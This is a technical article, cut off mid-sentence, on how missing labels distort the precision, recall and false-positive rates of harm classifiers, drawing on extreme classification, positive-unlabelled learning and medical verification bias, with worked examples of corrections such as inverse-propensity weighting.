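# Evaluating harm classifiers when most harmful examples are never labelled

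## Harm classifiers, their scores and the ways a label can be missing

A harm classifier is a model that decides whether a message, a post or the output of an AI system belongs to one or more categories of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence. Social platforms run these models on what their users write, and AI companies run them on chatbot requests and replies. To find out how well a classifier works, its operator compares its decisions with labels, which usually come from human reviewers. When there is a large volume of content, though, reviewers never see most of the harmful items, and for some kinds of harm there are no labels at all. The measured error rates then reflect missing labels as well as the classifier's mistakes.

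Extreme classification and survey sampling both offer tools for handling missing labels. Extreme classification is the branch of machine learning that assigns each item a few relevant labels out of thousands or millions, and its researchers have dealt with incomplete labels for more than a decade. Survey sampling offers the audit, in which reviewers examine a sample drawn by a stated rule so that it can represent the items they don't read.

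### What a classifier produces and how evaluators score it

OpenAI's free moderation service is a typical harm classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model takes text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories. Anything that scores above a threshold is flagged as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent messages.

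Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The classifier flags 800 messages, and 600 of those are harmful. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flagged it.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 true positives | 200 false positives | 800 |
| Not flagged | 400 false negatives | 998,800 true negatives | 999,200 |
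| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 600 of 800, or 75%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 200 of 999,000, or about 0.02%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 0.1%; one can also compute it over views, so that widely read posts count for more. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. Others avoid choosing a threshold and report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. OpenAI reports areas of 0.950 for its model on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment.

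One flag in four is wrong despite the seemingly negligible false-positive rate, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Precision therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the classifier, which matters a good deal when using test sets. The operator can fill in only the right-hand column of the table without knowing which messages are truly harmful.

### Extreme classification and the one-sided error

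Researchers in extreme classification ran into this problem with harmless data. *A Survey on Extreme Multi-label Learning* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of related searches on Bing, where the model picks from 101 million possible outputs. The standard illustration of missing labels is Wikipedia-500K, a dataset of about 1.8 million articles and some 500,000 categories. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person checking one category per second would need almost six days for a single article. No editor has done this, so an article has only the categories that some editor thought of.

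These datasets also have a long tail, meaning a few categories are very common and most have few examples. A quarter of the categories in Wikipedia-500K account for 80% of all assignments, and in Delicious-200K, another standard dataset, 4% of the categories account for the same share. The most common category in Wikipedia-500K has roughly 280,000 times as many articles as the least common.

Harm taxonomies are tiny by comparison, although they are growing. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) trains its classifiers on a taxonomy of 996 labels in three levels, with 16 broad categories at the top and 854 narrow ones at the bottom. At one second per label, a full check of one message would take under 17 minutes, which is feasible, but a full check of a million messages would take more than 31 years. Even with OpenAI's 13 categories, checking a million messages would take five months of nonstop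 work. Message streams therefore end up with missing labels, as Wikipedia does, though the cause is the number of messages rather than the number of categories to check for each one.

The notation from extreme classification carries over directly. For a given item and category, let Y be the true label, which is 1 if the item really belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. Let Ỹ be the observed label, which is 1 if somebody has recorded the item as belonging and 0 otherwise. Schultheis and colleagues assume that errors go one way only:

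Ỹ ≤ Y

The assumption is that every recorded label is correct, but some true labels may be missing. A label is missing when Y = 1 and Ỹ = 0. This assumption is reasonable for Wikipedia, where a human has confirmed every category an article carries, but nobody has confirmed that the other categories don't apply. It is less reasonable for harm data, because some labels come from keyword matches or other classifiers.

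The labelling propensity is the probability that a truly harmful item ends up with its label:

p(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, x)

where x stands for the content of the item. From the one-sided assumption it follows that the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the propensity:

P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = p(x) · P(Y = 1 | x)

If 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the example are labelled harmful, the average propensity is 10%, and dividing 100 by 0.1 recovers the 1,000. Inverse-propensity weighting applies the same idea to each message, counting every labelled positive as 1 divided by its chance of being labelled. This requires a propensity that is known and above zero, and in moderation it is usually unknown. The inclusion probability in an audit is used in a similar calculation, but the auditor knows it because they set it.

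Much confusion starts because a zero in a database can mean either that an example was judged harmless or that nobody labelled it. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023), a paper on image labelling, marks each category as 1, 0 or unannotated. The simplest way to train on such data is to treat every unannotated label as negative, which turns any true positives among them into false negatives. Moderation records often have no separate value for unannotated, so whoever uses them treats unlabelled examples as harmless without noticing it.

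### Four ways to end up without a label

Most often, a label is missing because nobody reviewed the item. For example, a man sends his former partner a threat in a private message, the classifier gives it a low score, she does not report it, and no reviewer opens it. The scale of this is easiest to see on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are both public. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) draws on 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million moderation labels from March to December 2025, about one label for every 96 posts. Most of the unlabelled posts are surely fine, but a stream of labels alone does not show whether a moderator cleared a post or no moderator saw it.

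A second possibility is that a reviewer checked the item for only some categories. For example, a reviewer working through a queue of hate reports might see a post that insults an ethnic group and urges its members to harm themselves, mark it as hate and move on, leaving the self-harm label blank. Instructions to annotators can cause such omissions systematically. Annotators for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training and testing guard models (harm classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of chatbots), were instructed to select the minimum set of categories that a text belongs to. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish test set, keeps exactly one category per item. Its annotators started with labels from an existing classifier, Llama Guard, saw that 99% of the items had a single hazard label, and adopted a single-label rule. That reasoning is a little circular, because the 99% reflects how Llama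 Guard assigns labels at least as much as it reflects the texts.

A label can also be missing because a reviewer looked for the right harm but failed to recognise it. When a reviewer sees only one message from a long exchange, an adult's request that a child keep their conversations secret can seem friendly. Similarly, *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, reports that the moderation system found violent images among protest photographs whose recorded violence level was zero.

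Finally, the taxonomy may have no category for the harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's early moderation model, presented eight categories, none of which covered advice on committing crimes. A reviewer in 2022 could have understood a shoplifting guide and still had no category for it. The current service has an "illicit" category, and OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example. *Aegis2.0* partly addresses the problem with an "Other" option that lets annotators write in their own category, so that these harms can at least be counted later. Reweighting cannot correct for harms that nobody has labelled at all, because their propensity (the probability of being labelled) is zero.

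The first three cases multiply. For a truly harmful item,

p = P(someone reviews it) × P(the reviewer checks this category) × P(the reviewer recognises the harm)

where each later probability assumes that the earlier step happened. With invented values of 10%, 80% and 90%, the propensity is 7.2%. If the operator then pays for a review of every single message, it rises to 72% and stops there, because more reviewing does nothing about narrow queues or overlooked harm. A missing category makes the middle term zero.

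A wrongly applied label looks like a missing label in the records but needs different treatment. For instance, an annotator may mark a post as hate although it quotes a slur in order to criticise it. This breaks the one-sided assumption that every harm label is correct. A classifier that rightly leaves the post alone is then counted as having missed a harmful post, whereas a missing label makes a correct flag count as a false alarm.

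Labelled harm can also be scarce because harm itself is rare. Among sampled user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and threatening hate in 0.017%. Even with perfect labelling, 10,000 random prompts would contain only about four that involve self-harm. The number of labelled cases is not enough to tell whether harm is rare or labels are missing. If reviewers label forty cases in a million messages, they may have found all forty that exist, or only one in ten of 400.

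### Where the labels come from

Most labels in a working system come from items that a classifier has already singled out, because labelling costs money. Markov and colleagues, for example, first draw a large random pool of production messages and score it with the current model. Three rules then select messages from the pool in parallel: one picks at random, one picks messages that score above a threshold for some category, and one picks messages that score near 0.5, where the model is least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen by this mixture received at least one harm label, compared with 3.4% of messages chosen purely at random. For threatening hate, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%.

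That is a large gain for training a model, but it is weak evidence about what the model misses, because the mixture favours messages that the model already scores as suspicious. A harmful message with a confidently low score can enter only through the random part. The quality checks have the same bias. For each category, the researchers audited ten items that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and used the second group to estimate recall. This catches harm that annotators overlooked, but only in items that the model had scored above 50%.

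Such gates are still in use. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content against a written policy. The report explains that OpenAI's similar internal model is too slow to run on everything, so smaller, faster classifiers determine which content it assesses. A gate can miss blatantly harmful content. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, lists harmful requests that OpenAI's moderation service at the time did not flag, including one for a story involving rape.

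User reports can identify harmful content whatever score the classifier gave it, but only if someone sees the content, objects to it and reports it. This works tolerably for public insults and badly for harm that everyone in the conversation agrees to, such as a drug sale. Fraud victims often don't yet know there is anything to report. Reports miss even more harm on chatbots, because a user who asks for weapon instructions and gets them is the only witness.

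Keyword search is an easy way to find explicit language, but it misses euphemisms, images without text and deliberate misspellings, such as "death" spelled with a 3 in one of the hateful training examples that Markov and colleagues discuss. It also picks up harmless texts that contain a keyword. *Protect* (2025), which describes a commercial guard system, reports that a manual audit of the public datasets used in it found many original labels were based on keyword tags rather than on reading the content in context. *VModA* likewise traces some of the noise in its image datasets to keyword matching on search engines and social media. Because keyword matching can mislabel harmless content as well as miss harmful content, data labelled this way do not satisfy the one-sided assumption.

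### How harm test sets are built

The remaining option is to build a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled items on which anyone can score a classifier. The one released with the OpenAI paper is still among the most used. Markov and colleagues could not publish production traffic, for privacy and legal reasons, so the released set contains text from CommonCrawl (a public scrape of the web) and text written by models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 1,680 items in it, 522 unsafe and 1,158 safe, and describes each of the eight category labels as a binary flag.

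A binary flag can't show that a category was never checked. We can't tell from either paper whether annotators checked every text against all eight categories, so a category without a positive flag could be a real negative or a missing label. Anyone computing scores per category should look for empty fields in the files before filling them with zeros. If the categories are merged into one safe-or-unsafe label, missing labels matter less for texts marked unsafe, because one confirmed category is enough to make a text unsafe. A "safe" label is correct only if all eight categories are truly negative.

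Merging criteria into one label can also hide how well a classifier does on each of them. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, argue that common benchmarks, including the OpenAI set, combine several criteria in one judgement and so lack true labels for each criterion. They derived substitutes by having GPT-4.1 score six aspects of each text and applying fixed rules to the scores. On the OpenAI set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 95% against the merged labels, but only 43% against the derived labels for whether a text gives usable instructions or vivid, imitable detail. The derived labels are approximations (for this criterion they agree with the original labels in 70% of cases), so the exact drop is uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to explain by labelling noise alone.

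The set is also out of date. OpenAI had to adapt one policy to later changes when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on the set in 2025, where the model reached an F1 of 82.9%. The company's 2026 document for developers cites the 2022 release as its public test data but reports scores for all 13 current categories. Somebody must have supplied labels for the additional categories, but OpenAI does not describe how.

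Scores on this set are also hard to treat as forecasts because nearly a third of its items are unsafe, compared with one in a thousand in the invented stream. If the classifier from the table kept its recall of 60% and its false-positive rate of 0.02% on this set, it would flag about 313 unsafe items and, on average, less than one safe item. Its precision would rise from 75% to 99.9% without any change to the classifier.

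Newer test sets differ from the 2022 one mainly in who decides the labels and how doubtful items are handled. Some still use human labellers. For the evaluation set in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), staff of the gaming platform Roblox attacked a chatbot with adversarial prompts. Three policy experts then labelled each of the 2,872 exchanges, and a label needed two votes. The set covers only the attacks that the staff thought of. *BELLS-O* (2026) has 100 items for each harm category, some handwritten, some from older datasets and some synthetic, plus 300 benign items. It deliberately excludes borderline content.

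Some datasets use language models as labellers. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, five models judge each item, and items are discarded unless at least four models agree. Human annotators later agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time on average. But the discarded items probably include much of the harm that a reviewer would also fail to recognise. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) handles disagreement better. It merges nine older datasets with mismatched categories, accepts a label when three models agree on both the verdict and the category, and sends disputed items to human annotators rather than discarding them.

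Every item in these sets has been judged, so the first kind of missing label disappears. The second kind remains, and default labels can cause it. In the training data for *GLiGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigns one of 14 harm categories to texts already labelled "unsafe", while every "safe" text becomes "benign" without further review. A harmful text mistakenly labelled "safe" therefore gets none of the 14 categories. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs texts from four public datasets with category definitions and gives a pair a 0 whenever the dataset does not list that category for the text. It sensibly limits these zeros to categories in the text's own taxonomy, since otherwise a category that annotators were never offered would count as a "no". The remaining zeros are still correct only if annotators listed every category that applied. In one of the paper's examples, a response listed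 under cybercrime gets a 0 for physical harm, which is right for most cybercrime but doubtful for an attack on a hospital.

OpenAI's internal test is the strictest. It counts a model as correct only if it matches the reference labels under every policy at once, so one missing label under one policy is enough to make a correct answer count as an error. The best model scored 52.2%.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the Bluesky study, comes closest to testing a classifier on a live stream because it uses a separate sample for each question. One sample contains posts that moderators labelled, another contains harmful posts that went unflagged, and a third contains 1,000 presumably safe posts for measuring false positives. The safe posts come from verified organisations such as news media and government bodies, where slang, sarcasm and quarrels are rarer than among ordinary users,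 so the measured false-positive rate is probably too low.

### Three assumptions about the chance of a label

Correcting for missing labels requires an assumption about the propensity. The most convenient assumption is that it is constant within a category, so that every hateful post has the same chance of being labelled, whatever it says. Schultheis and colleagues note that the standard method in extreme classification does this in practice, using one propensity per label. For harm, this would mean that reviewers catch veiled threats as often as explicit ones.

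A more realistic model lets the propensity depend on the content. Keyword search favours explicit wording, user reports favour public posts, and reviewers are more likely to recognise harm in a language they read well. But the propensity is then harder to estimate, because it is an unknown function of the text instead of one number per category, and the records contain only the cases where labelling succeeded.

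The third assumption is that the propensity depends on the classifier's verdict. This is a special case of content dependence, since a fixed classifier's verdict follows from the content. It needs separate treatment because the harmful messages the classifier misses are then the ones that go unlabelled. If reviewers open only the 800 flagged messages in the example, they find 600 harmful ones. All 600 were flagged, so the measured recall is 100%, even though another 400 harmful messages go unread.

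## How missing labels distort precision, recall and false-positive rates

Most services label some of the harm their classifier misses, for instance after a user report. An operator who reviews only flagged messages will measure recall as 100%. Labelling some of the missed harm lowers that figure, but it usually remains too high. Measured precision is too low, because some correctly flagged messages were never labelled harmful and so count as false positives.

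### Separate propensities for caught and missed harm

We can calculate the size of both errors by splitting the labelling propensity in two. Let p⁺ be the probability that a harmful message has a label if the classifier flagged it, and p⁻ the probability if the classifier missed it. Let r be the true recall. Assume that every harm label is correct and that the evaluator counts every unlabelled message as harmless.

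Missing labels don't change the number of flagged messages, but only a fraction p⁺ of the true positives among them have a label. Therefore

observed precision = p⁺ × true precision

For recall, suppose there are H harmful messages. The classifier catches r·H of them, and r·H·p⁺ of those have labels. It misses (1 − r)·H, and (1 − r)·H·p⁻ of those have labels. Dividing the labelled catches by all the labels cancels H:

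observed recall = r·p⁺ / (r·p⁺ + (1 − r)·p⁻)

Recall is easier to work with as odds, meaning the number of harmful messages caught for each one missed. The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by p⁺/p⁻. The error in measured recall therefore depends only on how thoroughly reviewers label flagged messages (p⁺) relative to the rest (p⁻), whereas the error in precision depends on p⁺ itself. If p⁺ equals p⁻, measured recall is right on average, however few labels there are. It is too high if p⁺ is larger and too low if p⁻ is larger, which can happen when a service automatically deletes flagged posts and reviewers mostly see what is left.

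In the running example, suppose that 90% of the harmful messages the classifier caught have labels, but only 10% of those it missed do. The true odds that the classifier catches a harmful message are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Caught messages are nine times as likely to be labelled, so the odds among labelled messages are 13.5, which gives a measured recall of 93.1% instead of the true 60%. The table compares this with a uniform labelling propensity of 0.58, which produces the same number of labels.

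| | Truth | p⁺ = 0.9, p⁻ = 0.1 | p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harmful, flagged | 600 | 540 | 348 |
| Known harmful, not flagged | 400 | 40 | 232 |
| Apparent false positives | 200 | 260 | 452 |
| Precision | 75% | 67.5% | 43.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 93.1% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.020% | 0.026% | 0.045% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Both sets of records contain 580 labels, so the operator cannot tell from the number of labels which distortion to expect. With unequal propensities, the classifier appears to have high recall and flag slightly too many harmless messages, but it actually misses two in five harmful messages. With a uniform propensity, its measured recall is correct, but more than half of its flags seem to be mistakes.

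Missing labels barely seem to change the false-positive rate, because the 999,000 harmless messages dominate its denominator. Even with no labels at all, the rate would be only 0.08%, four times the true rate. The count of apparent false positives is more useful to anyone worried about wrongly flagged users, although 60 of the 260 in the middle column are harmful messages without a label.

Observed precision also can never exceed p⁺. Suppose a company requires 95% precision before it lets a classifier delete posts by itself. If p⁺ is 0.9, even a perfect classifier would fail that test.

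The operator also cannot recover the true figures from the records without outside information. The records contain 540 labelled catches, 260 other flags and 40 labelled misses. These counts are consistent with very different values of recall, depending on p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that a catch and a miss are labelled. If both are 0.9, there are about 44 misses in total and recall is 93%. If p⁺ is still 0.9 but p⁻ is 0.01, there are 4,000 misses and recall is 13%.

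### When the labelled harm is a random sample

Machine-learning research on "positive and unlabelled" data, where only some positives are labelled and the status of everything else is unknown, often assumes that every positive is equally likely to be labelled. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, and conclude that treating the whole unlabelled set as negative underestimates true performance. That is correct for the right-hand column of the table, but it would be dangerous to rely on it for the middle column, where recall and F1 are both too high.

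If the labelled harm is a random sample, one more number is enough to recover the other scores. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formulas. Write α for prevalence and q for the share of all messages that the classifier flags. Then

precision = α·r / q

false-positive rate = (q − α·r) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.001, q = 0.0008 and r = 0.6, these formulas give the true precision of 75% and false-positive rate of 0.02%. But r has to be estimated from the labelled positives, and the estimate will be wrong if reviewers favoured flagged messages. Using the inflated recall of 93.1% gives an impossible precision of 116%. The evaluator can at least see that this is an error, whereas a milder bias would produce a wrong answer that looks believable.

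Evaluators also need an estimate of prevalence. Claesen and colleagues give the example of predicting diabetes from health-insurance records, which miss undiagnosed patients. The medical literature contains the incidence of diabetes, but few kinds of online harm have an equivalent published figure. In a test with 20,000 positives and 20,000 negatives, the researchers hid all but 5% of the positive labels. Given the correct share of hidden positives, their method produced bounds close to the true performance curves. Errors in that share affected precision more than the false-positive rate.

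Claesen and colleagues also warn that when labels are missing at random, the worse model can score higher. They compare two models on 5,000 labelled positives and 45,000 unlabelled items, using the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. If every unlabelled item is negative, the first model scores 72.5% and the second 73.2%. If a tenth of them are positive, the first scores 75.5% and the second 74.7%, so the order reverses.

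That reversal is doubtful. Jain and colleagues give the true area as (observed area − α/2) / (1 − α), where α is now the share of positives among the unlabelled items. Since α is the same for both models, the model with the higher observed area must also have the higher true area. For these two models the formula gives 75.0% and 75.8%. The published scores differ by the same 0.8 points in the opposite direction, so they may have been swapped in the table.

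Choosing between models by F1 can select the wrong one even when labels go missing at random. Suppose a second classifier flags 1,300 messages and catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Its true F1 is 0.70, against 0.67 for the classifier in the running example. If every harmful message has a 0.58 chance of being labelled, the second classifier's measured F1 is 0.49 and the first's is 0.50. The missing labels lower precision but leave recall unchanged, which favours the classifier that flags fewer messages.

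### A better classifier can lose to the one it would replace

Unequal labelling propensities cause a much larger problem when the labels were collected while one of the classifiers being compared was in use. Suppose the classifier described so far is the incumbent, and a challenger also flags 800 messages. The challenger catches 700 harmful messages, of which the incumbent caught 400 and missed 300. The challenger is better on every measure, with a true precision of 87.5% and a true recall of 70%.

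But the labels depend on what the incumbent flagged. Of the 400 harmful examples that both classifiers caught, 90% (360) have labels, compared with only 10% (30) of the 300 that only the challenger caught. The challenger therefore gets credit for catching 390 of the 580 labelled harmful examples.

| | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 75% | 87.5% |
| Observed precision | 67.5% | 48.8% |
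| True recall | 60% | 70% |
| Observed recall | 93.1% | 67.2% |

The challenger's observed recall is quite close to the truth, but the incumbent's is 33 points too high, so comparing the two is still misleading. The challenger is better because it catches 300 harmful messages that the incumbent misses, but 270 of them have no label and count as false alarms, which lowers its observed precision more than anything else does. Even a perfect classifier, which flagged the 1,000 harmful messages and nothing else, would show a precision of 58% on these records and appear less precise than the incumbent.

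If the challenger had been in use while reviewers worked, with the same two propensities, the result would reverse, with the challenger showing a recall of 95.5% and the old classifier 57.6%. In this example, the comparison mostly measures which model selected what the reviewers read.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to run both classifiers and send reviewers anything that either flags. Suppose reviewers label 90% of the harm in this combined set and 10% of the remaining harm. Observed recall is then 65.9% for the incumbent and 76.8% for the challenger, and observed precision is 67.5% and 78.8%, respectively. None of the four scores is accurate, but the better classifier scores higher on both measures.

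### Pooling categories hides the worst one

The propensities p⁺ and p⁻ can differ even if reviewers never see the classifier's output. They can differ just because some harm is easy for both the classifier and the reviewers to detect, while other harm is hard for both.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages fall into two categories. Category A, say explicit insults, has 900 messages. Each has a 50% chance of being labelled, and the classifier catches 95% of them. Category B, say grooming, has 100 messages. Each has a 2% chance of being labelled, and the classifier catches 10% of them. Within each category, the chance of being labelled doesn't depend on whether the classifier catches the message.

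The classifier catches 855 messages in A and 10 in B, so its pooled recall is 86.5%. On average, reviewers would label 450 messages in A, including 427.5 of the catches, and two in B, including 0.2 of the catches. An evaluator should therefore expect to see a pooled recall of 427.7 out of 452, or 94.6%. For the two categories together, p⁺ is 0.49 and p⁻ is 0.18, and the recall formula gives the same answer with these values.

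Category B makes up a tenth of the harm but less than half a percent of the labels, which also affects what the operator chooses to work on. If engineers raised recall in B from 10% to 90%, true pooled recall would rise by eight points, to 94.5%. Measured recall would rise by less than half a point, which the operator could easily dismiss as noise.

Reporting the categories separately removes this bias, since the propensity is uniform within each one. But recall for B is based on only two labelled messages, so it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it would be 0% about four times in five. Averaging the two categories' recalls with equal weight ensures that B affects the result, but makes the average depend heavily on those two messages.

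### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same kind of selection for decades under the name verification bias. A screening test is cheap and harmless, but the reference standard for diagnosing the disease may be a biopsy, so doctors biopsy people who test positive but few of those who test negative. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

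The arithmetic differs because a medical study normally leaves out people without a biopsy, whereas a moderation database often counts unreviewed messages as harmless. Suppose reviewers in the running example open a random 90% of flagged messages and a random 10% of the others, recognise all harm and record which messages they opened. If the evaluator uses that record to discard unopened messages, precision is correct at 75%, because the opened flagged messages are a random sample of all flagged messages. Recall is still wrong at 93.1%, and the false-positive rate becomes 0.18%, nine times the true rate, because most of the harmless messages were never opened.

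*Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. Pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with verification bias and 0.36 in studies without it. Specificity was 0.88 with the bias and 0.96 without it. The two groups of studies tested different people, so the bias may not fully explain the differences, but both are in the direction the theory predicts.

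A related problem arises when positives and negatives get different reference tests. In one study of blood clots, patients with a positive blood test had an ultrasound scan, while those with a negative test had only routine follow-up over three months, by which time a missed clot might have stopped causing symptoms. A service that sends flagged posts to trained reviewers and relies on user complaints for everything else has much the same design.

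The diagnostic odds ratio is a poor way to detect this bias. It is true positives times true negatives, divided by false positives times false negatives. If the chance of a biopsy depends only on the test result, that chance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out. Removing the bias from the pooled stool-test figures halves sensitivity but lowers the ratio only from about 17 to 13.5. Their article includes an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which incomplete verification raised the ratio by only 10%, which was not statistically significant, but this result does not show that the bias is small.

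The formula for observed recall can roughly estimate the bias in a real screening programme. *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice* (Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues, 2002) reports blood-test results for 41,261 men in Albuquerque, of whom 2,620 had a prostate biopsy within a year of the test. Among the men who had a biopsy, the usual cutoff had a sensitivity of 86%. But men above the cutoff were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men below it. If the biopsy decision depended only on the blood test, dividing the odds by 15 would lower the estimated sensitivity from 86% to 29%.

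The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because men who had a biopsy despite a normal result presumably had another warning sign. Still, a separate study of 6,691 men found a similar range. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) reports that Punglia and colleagues estimated the usual threshold might miss up to 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, which means sensitivities as low as 18% and 35%. They extrapolated from the men with biopsies to the rest using age, race, family history and other recorded factors, but acknowledged that an unrecorded factor might influence both the disease and the decision to biopsy.

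A cervical screening study in India measured the bias more directly by including random checks. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, 2010) gave 2,331 women three tests: a Pap smear, a visual inspection and a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. They referred every woman with at least one positive result for a closer examination of the cervix, and a biopsy if needed. They also examined a random 20% of all the women on the first day, whatever their results.

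For moderate or more serious lesions, the HPV test's sensitivity was 84.2% among fully examined women and 61.2% after correction, while its specificity rose from 81.3% to 90.9%. Sensitivity fell from 63.2% to 46.5% for the Pap smear and from 26.3% to 16.7% for visual inspection. The ranking of the three tests stayed the same, probably in part because a positive result on any of them led to a referral, so none had the advantage of being the only test that decided who was referred.

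These figures are less certain than they look because the study found only 19 cases. Only one of these was among the 304 women in the random group who had tested negative on every test, and the corrected count treats her as about five women. Gravitt and colleagues suspect that two of the three cases the HPV test missed were misdiagnoses, because a more sensitive method also found no virus in them, and they note that the correction magnifies such errors. When they counted only severe lesions and cancer, the HPV test's sensitivity was 100% before and after correction.

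Many researchers failed to notice verification bias in their own studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### What the standard correction requires

The standard correction comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification is Subject to Selection Bias*. For each test result, it estimates the share of people who have the disease and applies that share to everyone with the same result. It then computes sensitivity and specificity from the resulting counts.

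Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with 500 invented patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% (50 out of 55) and specificity is 58%. The correction scales the counts up to all 500 patients, giving 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. Sensitivity then falls to 57% (67 out of 117) and specificity rises to 91%.

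The same steps work in the running example if reviewers review a random 10% of the unflagged messages. They find 40 harmful messages among 99,920, which scales up to 400 among all 999,200, and recall returns to 60%. This amounts to weighting each reviewed message by the inverse of its chance of review.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to be ill as those who did not. It also needs biopsies from some people who tested negative. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the recommendation to choose these people at random, which can be hard to do. In their data from a prostate study with three screening tests, 221 men were negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy. He had it because software had flagged a suspicious area on his scan,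 so the correction's estimate for the other 220 is based on one man who was not chosen at random.

Even a random sample may not give a useful answer if it contains very few missed cases. In the example with 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if five cancers are found among the 40 people with normal scans, 77% if two are found, 87% if one is, and 100% if none are. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the reference test, mostly those with high test results. The corrected estimates of the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.758, close to the true value of 0.75, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the reference test would be about as precise. In the running example, missed harm is rarer than almost anything doctors screen for, at one unflagged message in 2,500.

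A sample with no missed cases can also encourage too much confidence. Bigras and de Marval (2005), in *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal*, screened 13,842 women in Switzerland with two tests. They obtained biopsies from 77% of the women with a positive result and from 502 randomly invited women who had tested negative on both. All 82 serious lesions they found were in the first group, so in this study the bias mainly affected specificity. But if 0.6% of the double negatives had serious lesions, a sample of 502 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Among the roughly 12,000 double negatives without a biopsy, that rate would mean about 70 missed lesions, nearly as many as the study found. Two other studies they cite also found none, which makes a number that high much less likely.

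Moderation services are most likely to violate the assumption that unflagged messages are checked at random, because they review these messages for a reason, such as a user report. Suppose reviewers open only 1,000 unflagged messages, all reported by users, and find the same 40 harmful ones. Applying that 4% rate to all 999,200 unflagged messages gives an estimate of nearly 40,000 missed harmful messages and a recall of 1.5%. The true recall is 60%, and the operator would have estimated it at 93% without the correction.

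## Correcting scores by weighting the labelled examples

The medical correction requires a record of which patients had a biopsy, but many moderation databases record only harm labels, not which other messages reviewers opened. Inverse-propensity weighting can correct the scores from the labels alone if the evaluator knows the labelling propensity of each labelled example.

### Why the weighting works

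Consider one message with true label Y, observed label Ỹ and labelling propensity p.

- If Y = 0, then Ỹ = 0, so Ỹ/p = 0.
- If Y = 1, then Ỹ/p is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p · (1/p) = 1.

In both cases the expected value of Ỹ/p is Y. The first line holds because, under the one-sided assumption, no harmless example is labelled harmful. The second holds only if p is correct and above zero.

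The sum of Ỹ/p over a group of messages is, on average, the number of harmful messages in the group. This holds even when labels depend on each other, for instance when a reviewer opens a whole thread at once, because expected values still add up. But the labels must not influence which messages are in the group. If engineers trained the classifier on the same labels, it will tend to flag the harmful messages that were labelled, and the weighted count of harmful messages it flags will be too high.

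Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions*, brought this method to extreme classification. Their main measures include precision at k, for which a model ranks all the categories for an article and the evaluator checks the top k:

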